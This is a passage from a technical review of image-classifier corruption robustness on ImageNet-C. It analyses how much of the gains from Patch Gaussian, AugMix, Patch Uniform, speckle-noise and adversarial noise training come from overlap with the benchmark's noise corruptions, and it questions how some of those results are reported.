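To check whether the improvement was limited to noise, Lopes and colleagues also calculated mCE without the three noise corruptions. This appears to be the first use of a non-noise mCE, since Ford and colleagues had left only Gaussian noise out of their average. The ResNet-50 results below are multiplied by 100, as is usual (the paper prints 75.3 as 0.753).

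| | Released JPEG files | In memory |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions included | 15 | 12 (no glass blur, motion blur or snow) |
| Errors divided by those of | AlexNet | the plain ResNet-50 |
| mCE, plain → Patch Gaussian | 75.3 → 71.4 | 100 → 87.2 |
| Non-noise mCE, plain → Patch Gaussian | 76.3 → 73.6 | 100 → 96.9 |
| Share of the gain that comes from noise | about 45% | about 82% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. On the released files, mCE falls by 3.9 points over 15 corruptions, a total of 58.5. The non-noise score falls by 2.7 points over 12 corruptions, a total of 32.4. The remaining 26.1 points, or 45% of the total, come from the three noises. If the gain were spread evenly across corruptions, their share would be 20% on the released files and 25% in memory.

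The 45% and 82% are not directly comparable because the two columns use different baselines and different sets of corruptions. Dividing the released-file errors by those of the plain ResNet-50, and keeping only the 12 corruptions in the second column, raises 45% to about 52%. Most of the difference remains, and it comes from the noise scores. On the nine shared non-noise corruptions, Patch Gaussian lowers errors by similar amounts, 3.7% on the released files and 3.1% on corruptions generated in memory. On noise, it lowers errors by 12% on the released files and 42% in memory, which is consistent with the earlier finding that JPEG compression can undo much of the benefit of noise training.

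Excluding the noise corruptions from the average also reverses one ranking. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet has an mCE of 73.8 on the released files, 2.4 points worse than Patch Gaussian. Without the noise corruptions, it scores 73.1, half a point better than Patch Gaussian. The paper's claim that Patch Gaussian outperforms all other models even on non-noise corruptions is therefore wrong for this comparison.

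Lopes and colleagues are more cautious in their claims about a version of Stylized ImageNet without the fine-tuning. They matched its mCE of 69.3 with a Patch Gaussian model after lowering their minimum clean accuracy to 74.6%. When noise corruptions are excluded, Stylized ImageNet has the lower mCE (69.9 versus 71.8), and they acknowledge that Patch Gaussian's gains are more concentrated in noise.

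The share of Patch Gaussian's gain that comes from the noise corruptions also depends on the baseline. Rusak and colleagues list the published Patch Gaussian scores next to their own plain ResNet-50, with overall accuracy in brackets because the augmentation overlaps with the test noise. Accuracy rises from 39.2% to 43.6% overall, but only from 42.3% to 43.7% without the noise corruptions. Noise accounts for about 70% of the CE gain over this baseline, compared with 45% over Lopes and colleagues' original baseline. Both comparisons use the same Patch Gaussian model, but the plain network has a CE on noise of about 82 in Rusak and colleagues' paper and about 71 in Lopes and colleagues'. A fair estimate needs a baseline from the same codebase as the Patch Gaussian model.

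Some of the improvement does transfer to corruptions other than noise, though. In the released files, Patch Gaussian improves the ResNet-50 on 11 of the 12 non-noise corruptions (all but brightness). It helps on fog (58.9 to 56.6) and contrast (74.8 to 71.4), while whole-image Gaussian noise made the same network slightly worse on both. The ResNet-200 improves on all 12, and its non-noise mCE falls from 68.6 to 63.4.

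Lopes and colleagues again explain this in terms of spatial frequencies. Patch Gaussian leaves clean regions where fine detail is still useful, so the network is less likely to learn to discard it. When they tested the networks on only the high frequencies of an image, Patch Gaussian models did about as well as plain ones, and models trained on whole-image noise did much worse. However, the ResNet-200 also improved on fog when the training noise covered most of each image. Either a small clean area is enough or the stronger noise matters, and the experiments don't show which.

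Leaving some images in each batch free of noise also keeps some pixels clean. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned with noise at σ = 0.5 and left half of each batch clean. This lowered the average CE on the non-noise corruptions by about 6.5 points from their own baseline, more than twice the 2.7-point reduction from Patch Gaussian.

### AugMix and its exclusion rule

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, avoided noise altogether. Their method builds three altered copies of an image, each by applying a chain of one to three random operations such as rotation, translation or posterizing. It then blends the copies with each other and with the original:

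mixed image = m·x + (1 − m)·[w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x)]

Here x is the original image, the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognizable, but blending limits the damage while keeping the variety.

AugMix makes two such mixtures of each image and trains the network to give similar predictions for all three versions:

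loss = L(x, y) + λ·JS(p, p₁, p₂)

L and λ mean the same as in DiGN's loss, and p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the original and the two mixtures. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their mean, on average.

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, minus any that overlap with ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, and added no noise or blur. The benchmark's rules didn't require them to remove sharpness or Cutout, which are not among the 15 test corruptions. They applied the same exclusions to their AutoAugment baseline, and *AugMax* (2021), an adversarial extension of AugMix, keeps them too.

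Applying the rule requires judging which operations are alike, which is how posterizing stayed in even though it resembles JPEG compression. Lopes and colleagues had removed contrast and some colour changes from AutoAugment in the same way. They call the process imperfect because other operations could still be correlated with the corruptions.

AugMix avoids noise, so it misses an easy improvement in average error over all corruptions. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) added a mixture of three kinds of noise to AugMix training on CIFAR-100. A DenseNet's error fell from 37.9 to 34.5% over 19 corruptions, but went from 35.9 to 36.0% over the 15 that are not noise. The whole improvement was on noise, so a comparison by overall error would favour the version that broke the rule.

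### Patch Uniform

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to use Patch Gaussian as a baseline, but the test set includes Gaussian noise. They therefore filled the patches with uniform noise, called the result Patch Uniform, and tuned it over 30 combinations of settings. The benchmark's rules explicitly permit this.

The table averages their ResNet-50 results by category. The ImageNet-C rows give CE, and the ImageNet-P rows the flip rate, which is how often the prediction changes from one frame to the next, relative to AlexNet. Lower is better in every row.

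| | Plain | Patch Uniform | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, 3 noises | 80.3 | 68.3 | 66.0 |
| ImageNet-C, 12 others | 80.8 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet-P, 2 noises | 56.0 | 28.5 | 43.5 |
| ImageNet-P, 8 others | 57.5 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Uniform lowers CE by 12 points on each of the three noise corruptions and by an average of 5 on the others. The noise corruptions account for about 37% of its total gain, compared with 23% for AugMix. This suggests that Patch Uniform overlaps with the test noise but doesn't prove it, since a randomised AutoAugment with no noise operations gets 40% of its smaller gain from the same corruptions.

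The results are much clearer on ImageNet-P, where Patch Uniform cuts the flip rate from 57 to 32 on Gaussian noise and from 55 to 25 on shot noise. No other method gets below 45 on Gaussian noise or 40 on shot noise, and the randomised AutoAugment only reaches 53 and 46. On the other eight perturbations, Patch Uniform is about 14 points behind AugMix. It still has the second-best average flip rate among the individual methods, but its lead over the next one, a network with smoother pooling layers, shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.6 when the two noise perturbations are left out.

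So changing the distribution did not remove the advantage, as one would expect from the earlier finding that training on Gaussian noise protects equally against uniform noise. A likely reason is that the first layer of a ResNet-50 removes most of the difference in shape between the two distributions. It computes weighted sums of 147 values (7 × 7 pixels in three colours). By the central limit theorem, the noise in such a sum is close to Gaussian even when the individual draws are uniform, provided that they are independent and a few large weights don't dominate.

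Siedel and colleagues tested uniform noise without patches. Training on faint uniform noise, up to 0.02 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, lowered average error on the CIFAR corruptions by 2.7 points, but by only 0.3 when they left out the noise corruptions. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, doubling the noise lowered overall error further but raised non-noise error to 47.0%, compared with 46.2% for the plain network. They also found that robustness carried over between most shapes of noise, except noise that sets a few values to 0 or 1, as impulse noise does. Patch Uniform nevertheless improves as much on impulse noise as on the other two noise corruptions.

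The results show no sign that uniform noise handicaps the original method, although settling the question would require training both versions in one codebase with equal tuning. Patch Uniform's mCE is about three points higher than Patch Gaussian's (74.3 against 71.4), but its plain network also scores higher (80.6 against 75.3), so the gap is probably due to the codebase. Relative to its own baseline, Patch Uniform cuts CE by 15% on noise and 6% elsewhere, while Patch Gaussian, on the released files, cuts it by 12% and 3.5%. Clean accuracy falls by about half a point in both cases.

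AugMix's advantage on non-noise corruptions doesn't depend on replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise either. It leads Patch Uniform by almost seven points on the 12 non-noise corruptions, and in Rusak and colleagues' table its accuracy on the same 12 is 6.7 percentage points higher than that of the original Patch Gaussian. Mintun found that AugMix and Patch Gaussian had errors of 49.2% and 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but were four points apart on ImageNet-C-bar, a benchmark of deliberately different corruptions.

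## Training on speckle noise

Patch Uniform avoids training on the test noise by sampling from a different distribution. Speckle noise is an even easier substitute, and a clearer case of near overlap, because the ImageNet-C code already includes it as the extra noise corruption.

### A baseline from outside the test set

Rusak and colleagues trained a baseline on speckle noise to avoid the exact overlap between their Gaussian-noise baseline and the test corruptions. They bracket a score when a training corruption is also in the test, so the speckle score needs no brackets.

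Training on speckle noise started from the same network and learning rate as training on Gaussian noise, and the speckle noise came from ImageNet-C's own code. Training stopped after 10 epochs instead of 30 to 90 because the network converged faster than those trained on Gaussian noise. The paper doesn't specify the strength of the speckle noise or whether half of each batch stayed clean, as in the Gaussian runs, so an exact replication would need the paper's code.

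The speckle-trained network reached 46.4% accuracy on the released JPEG files, up from 39.2% for the plain ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues call it "a very simple baseline" and point out that it beats almost all earlier methods, including Stylized ImageNet at 45.2%. However, the speckle-trained network's accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions averages only about 44.6%, two points below Stylized ImageNet.

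### Is following the rule enough?

The main argument for allowing speckle noise is that Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule, as worded, permits it. A rule based on names is also easy to check, whereas a stricter one would require someone to decide how similar is too similar. There can also be good reasons to train on speckle noise apart from the benchmark, because it occurs in radar images and under laser light.

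The argument against training on speckle noise is that it can cause the overestimate of robustness that the rule is meant to prevent. The rule's wording is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "directly fitting the types of ImageNet-C corruptions should be avoided", but they use "type" both for single corruptions and for the four general categories. If "type" means a category here, speckle training directly fits the noise type.

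Speckle noise was meant for validation, so training on it also leaves no unseen noise for tuning. Mintun compares robustness research to an ordinary learning problem, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. In those terms, speckle training moves a validation example into the training set. Mintun considers the extra corruptions too similar to the test corruptions even for validation, and recommends treating augmentations that are similar to the test corruptions with the same care as identical ones.

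Hendrycks, the benchmark's lead author, later raised the same concern in *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which proposes an augmentation that mixes training images with fractals and other intricate pictures. *PixMix* compares this method separately with noise augmentations, including speckle training, because they sometimes nearly overlap with the test and "may have an unfair advantage".

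Rusak and colleagues do not entirely follow a rule based on names when they bracket scores. They also bracket the score of a network trained on learned noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, because this training overfits to the noise category. Like speckle noise, this learned noise is not a named test corruption, so the same reasoning would put brackets around the speckle score.

### How closely speckle training resembles Gaussian training

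Rusak and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison between near and exact overlap. The last column below gives results for their network trained on the five Gaussian noise strengths used in the test. The category averages are calculated from their rounded accuracies (in percent).

| Test corruptions | Clean training | Speckle training | Gaussian training, five test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
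| Gaussian noise | 29 | 55 | 67 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 58 | 65 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 64 |
| Four blurs | 35.3 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Four weather corruptions | 46.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Four digital corruptions | 45.5 | 48.8 | 49.8 |

Speckle training has no additional benefit over Gaussian training outside the noise category, where the two networks' accuracies differ by two points on JPEG compression and by no more than one on each of the other 11 corruptions. On the three noises, speckle training raises average accuracy by 27 points and Gaussian training by 39, so near overlap gives about 70% of the noise gain from exact overlap.

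Training on speckle noise helps most on shot noise, as expected from the formulas, but it also raises accuracy on impulse noise by 25 points. The overlap therefore extends beyond the two most similar noises.

A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. Akbiyik (2023), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, trained ResNet-18s on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, one of easily distinguished classes and one of dog breeds. Each network trained on one kind of noise at one of five strengths. Akbiyik made the strengths comparable by matching them on structural similarity, which measures how well an altered image preserves the original's brightness, contrast and structure.

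At matched strengths, Gaussian and speckle noise have the same standard deviation at a pixel brightness between about 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the level. This supports comparing the two on mid-grey. Akbiyik found that training on Gaussian, speckle or shot noise had such similar effects that the three could be interchangeable, and that one was probably enough. None protected sufficiently against salt-and-pepper noise.

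Akbiyik recommends speckle noise over the other two, partly because it gave higher accuracy than Gaussian noise on clean images in six of ten comparisons and lower accuracy in three. This is weak evidence because each test set had only 500 images. The finding that the noises behave alike is more useful here, although it is based on patterns in a chart of accuracies.

The test noises are also similar to one another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained networks on each of the 15 test corruptions in turn and found that robustness to one of the three noises implies robustness to the other two. They didn't include speckle noise, but an augmentation that resembles any one of the test noises should improve results on all three.

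Leaving speckle noise out of the test set therefore makes little difference to how the average score should be interpreted, and the score needs the same brackets as one from Gaussian training.

### Where the gain in mCE comes from

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues report that speckle training lowers a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 68.3. The table below breaks this down by corruption, with the values in each row in the same order as the corruptions listed there.

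| Corruptions | CE, plain | CE, speckle | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot, impulse noise | 80, 82, 83 | 51, 47, 55 | 29 + 35 + 28 = 92 |
| Defocus, glass, motion, zoom blur | 75, 89, 78, 80 | 70, 83, 77, 80 | 5 + 6 + 1 + 0 = 12 |
| Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 78, 75, 66, 57 | 76, 71, 66, 57 | 2 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 6 |
| Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | 71, 85, 77, 77 | 70, 82, 72, 69 | 1 + 3 + 5 + 8 = 17 |
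| All 15 | | | 127 |

Dividing 127 by 15 gives a reduction of 8.5 points, which matches the published 8.4 apart from rounding. The three noises account for

92 / 127 = 72%

of the reduction, although they are only 20% of the benchmark. The non-noise scores are:

- plain ResNet-50: 908 / 12 = 75.7
- speckle training: 873 / 12 = 72.8

CE on the non-noise corruptions falls by 2.9 points on average, about a third of the reduction in mCE. If CE on the noise corruptions had also fallen by only 2.9 points, mCE would have been about 73.8 instead of 68.3. Noise accounts for a slightly larger share of the improvement in plain accuracy than in mCE, at about 75%.

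Speckle training doesn't improve results on zoom blur, fog or brightness, and it improves them by only one point each on motion blur and contrast. JPEG compression, glass blur, defocus blur and pixelation account for over two thirds of the improvement on non-noise corruptions. All four mainly damage fine detail, which fits Yin and colleagues' explanation that noise training makes a network rely less on high frequencies. Unlike the Gaussian training in their experiments, speckle training doesn't make results on fog or contrast worse. Error on clean images rises from 23.9% to 24.2%.

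A method can improve on noise without training on it, so the 72% does not measure how much of the gain is due to overlap. AugMix uses no noise and still lowers the three noise CEs by 13 to 16 points. Speckle training lowers them by 28 to 35 points, so overlap probably explains a large part of its noise gain, but not necessarily all of it. Comparing methods on the non-noise score avoids having to estimate that part.

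These results almost certainly come from the same network that Rusak and colleagues tested, so they should not count as independent confirmation of that experiment. The two papers report identical CEs for the speckle network on 14 of the 15 corruptions and differ by one point on pixelation. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree so closely. The 72% therefore describes a single trained network, and another training run or a different noise strength could change it somewhat.

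### Results on natural image shifts

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested speckle training on four sets of images with no artificial corruptions, so any gain on these sets is evidence that the training helps with more than added noise. Two of the sets, StreetView StoreFronts and DeepFashion Remixed, have their own training data, so the networks tested on them learned to recognise businesses and clothing instead of ImageNet classes.

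| Test images | Measure | Plain | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | error, % | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Real Blurry Images | error, % | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| StoreFronts, same conditions as training | error, % | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| StoreFronts, older camera | error, % | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| StoreFronts, 2017 | error, % | 27.7 | 29.2 |
| StoreFronts, 2018 | error, % | 28.3 | 29.5 |
| StoreFronts, France | error, % | 56.7 | 57.4 |
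| DeepFashion, same conditions as training | precision score, higher is better | 77.6 | 78.9 |
| DeepFashion, average of eight shifts | precision score, higher is better | 55.1 | 55.8 |

ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of drawings, toys and other renditions, so an improvement of 1.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which images were chosen. Speckle training slightly raises the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, from 7.9% to 8.1%, so the improvement on renditions is not just the result of the network becoming more accurate in general.

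Speckle training still lowers ImageNet-R error only a little, and by less than its mCE would suggest. Its mCE is slightly better than that of Stylized ImageNet (68.3 against 69.3), but Stylized ImageNet lowers ImageNet-R error by three times as much, to 58.5%.

Real Blurry Images is a much smaller test. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry". An improvement of 1.8 points therefore means 18 fewer mistakes. If the plain network alone were right on 66 images and the speckle network alone on 84, the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The improvement is consistent with results on the artificial blurs in ImageNet-C, where speckle training lowers average error from about 65% to 62%. Together, the two results make a modest benefit on blur plausible.

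Speckle training slightly raises error on every test set of StreetView StoreFronts, where the task is to sort pictures of shopfronts into 20 kinds of business. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a newer camera system, and each shifted test set changes the camera, the year or the country. Error rises by 0.7 to 1.5 points on the shifted sets and by 1.3 points on pictures taken under the training conditions. Speckle training therefore seems to have made the classifier slightly worse in general, without noticeably changing its sensitivity to the shifts.

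The average gain of 0.7 on DeepFashion Remixed is also less than it seems. This dataset tests whether a network can still label clothes when their size, the camera's viewpoint or zoom, or the amount hidden from view changes. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when the network ranks correct labels above wrong ones. Almost all of the gain comes from clothes that nobody is wearing, where the score rises from 50.5 to 55.7. On the other seven shifts, four scores rise by about one point or less and three fall by similar amounts. The score under the training conditions rises by 1.3, more than the average over the shifts, so the results don't show an increase in robustness itself.

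The four tests show that speckle training helps with more than artificial noise, but they give little evidence of general robustness. The benefit is clearest on ImageNet-R, where textures change, and there is no consistent benefit when the camera, country or viewpoint changes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the other augmentations they tested did little for those shifts either, so this weakness is not specific to speckle noise.

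Speckle training is most likely to help with grainy photographs taken in low light, which none of the four tests was designed to cover. Its small gains elsewhere are therefore no reason to dismiss it for a camera that produces noisy pictures. A test on actual sensor noise would be a better measure of its value for that use than either mCE or ImageNet-R.

### Later uses of speckle noise

In the PixMix comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues found the same concentration of gains on ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable as an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Speckle training did well overall, but mostly because of its results on Gaussian and shot noise, two of the ten perturbations. On the other eight, PixMix gave the most stable predictions of the methods compared.

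More recent papers use speckle noise for other purposes. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025), on learning image features without labels, adds Gaussian, shot and speckle noise using ImageNet-C's definitions. Its speckle settings are σ = 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the strongest well above ImageNet-C's maximum of 0.6. The goal is robustness to noise itself, so similarity between the noises is less of a problem than it would be for a claim about unseen corruptions.

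*Structural Preservation Governs Data Augmentation in Deep Learning-Based Laser Speckle Material Classification* (2026) concerns the physical pattern that laser light makes on a surface, which is used to identify the material and is not image damage. The paper cites Rusak and colleagues for the finding that robustness can improve when training perturbations more closely match the test corruptions. This claim is narrower than the one Rusak and colleagues emphasised, which was surprisingly good generalisation to unseen corruptions, and it fits the speckle results better.

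Excluding noise by type is still current practice. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) uses random noise in patches as one of its comparison methods and leaves out every noise type that the test sets contain, but the remaining types can still closely resemble the excluded ones.

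## Noise learned by an adversary

Gaussian, uniform and speckle noise are distributions chosen in advance. Rusak and colleagues also used Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), in which a small neural network, the generator, learns the noise that most disrupts the classifier while the classifier trains on that noise. ANT does not specify any test corruption, so its overlap with the test depends on what the generator learns.

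### How ANT works

The generator turns random numbers from a normal distribution into a noise pattern δ, which the method adds to a training image. Both networks train on the same objective, in opposite directions:

min over θ, max over φ: average of L( f(clip(x + δ)), y ), with δ = g(z) and ‖δ‖ = ε

Here f is the classifier with weights θ, g is the generator with weights φ, z stands for the random numbers, and L is again the classification loss on image x with label y. The length of the noise, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Training alternates between changing φ to raise the loss and changing θ to lower it.

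The generator has four layers of 1x1 convolutions. Each layer applies the same calculation at every pixel, using only that pixel's values, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at the next, though the three colours within a pixel can vary together. The generator receives only random numbers as input, so it can't adapt the noise to a particular image. A shortcut adds these random numbers to the output, and the weights start near zero, so each generator begins by producing ordinary Gaussian noise and moves away from it during training.

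The noise has a fixed length because the generator could otherwise raise the loss just by making the noise stronger. Rusak and colleagues set this length, ε, to 135, which matches Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 after clipping. A 224 × 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so the typical change per value is 135/√150,528, or about 0.35. They also tried increasing the length as the classifier improved, but this did not help.

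Half of each training batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier generators. This replay, an idea from reinforcement learning, stops the classifier from forgetting how to handle earlier noise. A generator can also get stuck on one kind of noise, so the method replaces it every one-third of an epoch with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier. Training uses about 240 generators over 80 epochs.

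A second version replaces the 1x1 kernels in one layer with 3x3 kernels, so each noise value depends on a small block of random numbers and neighbouring pixels can vary together. Rusak and colleagues wanted noise that looked more like rain or snow, which form small patches and streaks. They call the two versions ANT 1x1 and ANT 3x3. The larger kernels make the noise more harmful at a given length, so they reduced ε to 70, a typical change of 0.18 per value, to keep the training loss similar.

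### Learned noise as an attack and a defence

Learned noise is a much stronger attack than Gaussian noise. The median length needed to make a plain ResNet-50 misclassify an image was 16.2 for learned noise (about 0.04 per value) and 39.0 for Gaussian noise (about 0.10 per value). Four separately trained generators gave an average of 15.7, so the result depends little on the generator's random starting point.

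They then tested trained networks in the same way. The conference version of the paper gives these median lengths, where higher means more robust. For the last column, they trained new generators against each finished network.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| Gaussian, five test levels | 130.1 | 130.7 | 24.0 |
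| ANT 1x1 | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Training on the five Gaussian levels protects almost as well as ANT against Gaussian and uniform noise, but gives little protection against learned noise. ANT protects against all three. The learned noise therefore differs from Gaussian noise. For ImageNet-C, though, it matters more that training on learned noise protects against Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions.

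The network trained only at σ = 0.5 does surprisingly badly on Gaussian noise, given that its training noise had a length of about 135. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found a likely reason, which they call σ-overfitting. A network trained at one noise strength can do worse on weaker noise than on noise of that strength. They trained a ResNet-18 with Gaussian noise on half of each batch, and its loss peaked at about σ = 0.2, where it was 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45. The length 74.8 corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.2. Rusak and colleagues' test stops at the first mistake, so it probably stops in the range where the network is weakest.

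The comparison between 136.7 and 74.8 therefore exaggerates what the adversary adds. ANT's lead over the five-level network on Gaussian noise is only about 5%. ANT also trains at a single length but shows no such weakness, perhaps because its noise is more varied.

### Which parts of the method matter

The supplement to the conference paper, *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, compares ANT 1x1 with generators of different depths. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent.

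| Generator | Adjustable weights | All 15 corruptions | 12 non-noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian, σ = 0.5) | 0 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| 1 layer | 12 | 49.5 | 46.6 |
| 2 layers | 143 | 50.8 | 47.2 |
| 3 layers | 563 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 4 layers (default) | 983 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| 5 layers | 1,403 | 50.7 | 47.0 |

The one-layer generator is a useful control because its noise is always Gaussian. Its 12 weights can only mix the three colour channels and shift their averages, so it can change the colour and brightness of the noise but not the shape of its distribution. Its results are close to those of plain Gaussian training. Any benefit from learning a different shape must therefore come from the deeper generators.

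That benefit is small outside the noise category, where the four deeper generators score between 47.0% and 47.7%, compared with 47.1% for plain Gaussian training. Only the default depth is clearly ahead, and its 0.6-point lead is about the same as the spread among the deeper generators. With one training run per setting, this is weak evidence that learned noise transfers better than Gaussian noise.

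Replay matters more. Without it, ANT 1x1 falls from 51.1 to 48.9% overall and from 47.7 to 46.5% on the non-noise corruptions, both below plain Gaussian training. Rusak and colleagues also call the restarts crucial but give no scores for training without them.

In another test, a classifier trained on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions reached 51.1% overall, the same as ordinary ANT, and 47.3% excluding the noise corruptions. The paper describes this test only briefly, but the result suggests that a varied collection of noises may be enough and that continuing to train the two networks against each other adds little.

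### Brackets for one version but not the other

Rusak and colleagues bracket ANT 1x1's overall score to mark its overfitting to the noise category, but leave ANT 3x3's score of 50.4% unbracketed. In the preprint, they argue that locally correlated noise is "different enough to not cause overfitting to the Noise categories".

The conference version omits this argument. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge there that generated noise can sometimes be close to the test noises, and they give this as a reason for extending the method to 3x3 kernels. They still report the 3x3 score without brackets but no longer explain why.

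In a shorter workshop version, *Increasing the Robustness of DNNs Against Image Corruptions* (2020), Rusak and colleagues bracketed all of AugMix's ImageNet-C scores because posterizing resembles JPEG compression. The later versions mention the resemblance but drop the brackets. One table in the supplement brackets the ANT 1x1 score for ResNet-50 but not for DenseNet-121. A missing bracket is therefore not good evidence that the training augmentations are separate from the test corruptions.

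The two published averages offer a better check, because together they determine the accuracy on the three noise corruptions:

noise accuracy = (15 × accuracy on all − 12 × accuracy on non-noise) / 3

For ANT 3x3 this gives (15 × 50.4 − 12 × 47.0) / 3 = (756 − 564) / 3 = 64%. Rounding in the published averages shifts the result by at most half a point. The result matches the scores for the individual corruptions, which are 65% on Gaussian noise and 64% on both shot and impulse noise.

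| Training | All 15 | Brackets? | 12 non-noise | 3 noises, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 39.2 | no | 42.3 | 27 |
| Speckle | 46.4 | no | 44.5 | 54 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 49.4 | yes | 47.1 | 59 |
| Gaussian, five test levels | 49.2 | yes | 45.2 | 65 |
| ANT 1x1 | 51.1 | yes | 47.7 | 65 |
| ANT 3x3 | 50.4 | no | 47.0 | 64 |

On the noise corruptions, ANT 3x3 is within about a point of both ANT 1x1 and the network trained on the exact Gaussian settings in the test. It gets 97% of the Gaussian-trained network's noise gain. Noise accounts for 66% of ANT 3x3's total improvement over the plain network, slightly more than the 64% for ANT 1x1, whose score is bracketed. If the brackets are meant to warn readers that noise has inflated an average, the 3x3 score should be bracketed too.

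Locally correlated noise might, however, really differ from the test noises and still teach a network to handle them. In that case, the 64% would show that the network had generalised, and Rusak and colleagues would be right to leave out the brackets.

The design of the generator makes this explanation less convincing. A 3x3 kernel can learn to ignore neighbouring pixels, so the 3x3 generator can still produce independent noise. Kireev and colleagues point out that the shortcut and the replay leave some Gaussian noise in the mixture, and conclude that ANT "partially overlaps" with the test corruptions. The shortcut alone doesn't guarantee this overlap, because the rest of the generator could learn to cancel the Gaussian noise. Training ANT 3x3 without the shortcut and checking how similar its noise is to the test noises would help test the explanation.

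Kireev and colleagues' labelling isn't entirely consistent either. They warn that removing only Gaussian noise from the test is not enough, but in the main text they call Gaussian augmentation the only overlapping method in their comparison, and they discuss ANT's overlap only in an appendix.

### The gain outside the noise category

Rusak and colleagues argue that ANT's results are not due to overfitting to noise, because accuracy also rises on the other corruptions. ANT 3x3 raises average accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions from 42.3 to 47.0%, without lowering accuracy on clean images. It beats the plain network on 11 of the 12, gaining about ten points on pixelation and nine on glass blur, and loses about two points on fog. The network must therefore have learned more than how to handle pixel noise.

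But plain Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 reaches 47.1% on the non-noise corruptions, so the gain there doesn't show that the adversary or the local correlations helped. ANT 3x3 leads the Gaussian-trained network by one point in the overall average, entirely because of the three noises. The same is true of mCE. *game of noise*, the paper's code page, lists 63.4 for ANT 3x3 and 64.5 for Gaussian training, but their average CEs on the non-noise corruptions are almost identical, at about 69.

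The two networks do have different strengths. ANT 3x3 is more accurate on snow (39 against 35%), frost (46 against 44%) and contrast (41 against 39%), but less accurate on all four blurs, with the largest loss on zoom blur (38 against 42%). It also beats ANT 1x1 on snow by three points (39 against 36%), which Rusak and colleagues plausibly attribute to learned patterns that resemble snow. This gain is the best evidence that local correlations help, but it may also reflect a near overlap with a weather corruption, since they designed the 3x3 version with rain and snow in mind.

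Adding Stylized ImageNet gives a similar result. Rusak and colleagues filled each batch with 25% clean images, 30% stylized images and 45% images with learned noise. ANT 3x3 reached 52.6% overall, their best score, and 50.6% on the 12 non-noise corruptions. Plain Gaussian noise combined with the stylized images averages about 50.5% on the same 12. The stylized images provide most of the extra non-noise accuracy, but they lower accuracy on clean photographs by two points.

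ANT's non-noise gain also varies between networks. On DenseNet-121, ANT 1x1 raises non-noise accuracy from 44.0 to 46.8%, a gain of 2.8 points compared with 5.4 on ResNet-50. Overall accuracy rises from 42.1 to 50.3%. The same formula shows noise accuracy rising from about 35 to 64%, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the overall improvement. On the handwritten digits of MNIST-C, ANT 1x1 and plain Gaussian training both reach 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for an ordinary network.

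### Ordinary adversarial training

ANT borrows its form from adversarial training, an older defence against deliberate attacks on classifiers. The usual objective is

min over θ: average of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ) ]

Ordinary adversarial training takes the maximum inside the average over images, so each image gets its own worst perturbation, which can follow that image's edges and textures. ANT takes the maximum outside the average, so one noise distribution has to work against all the images and cannot follow the details of any one of them.

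Rusak and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also helps with corruptions. They used three adversarially trained ImageNet networks from other groups. Two had ordinary adversarial training, and the third, an AlexNet, was trained with universal perturbations, which are single patterns designed to fool the network on every image. The table shows percent accuracy on the JPEG files, and the noise column is the average of the individual noise scores.

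| Network and training | All 15 | 3 noises | 12 non-noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 39.2 | 26.7 | 42.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
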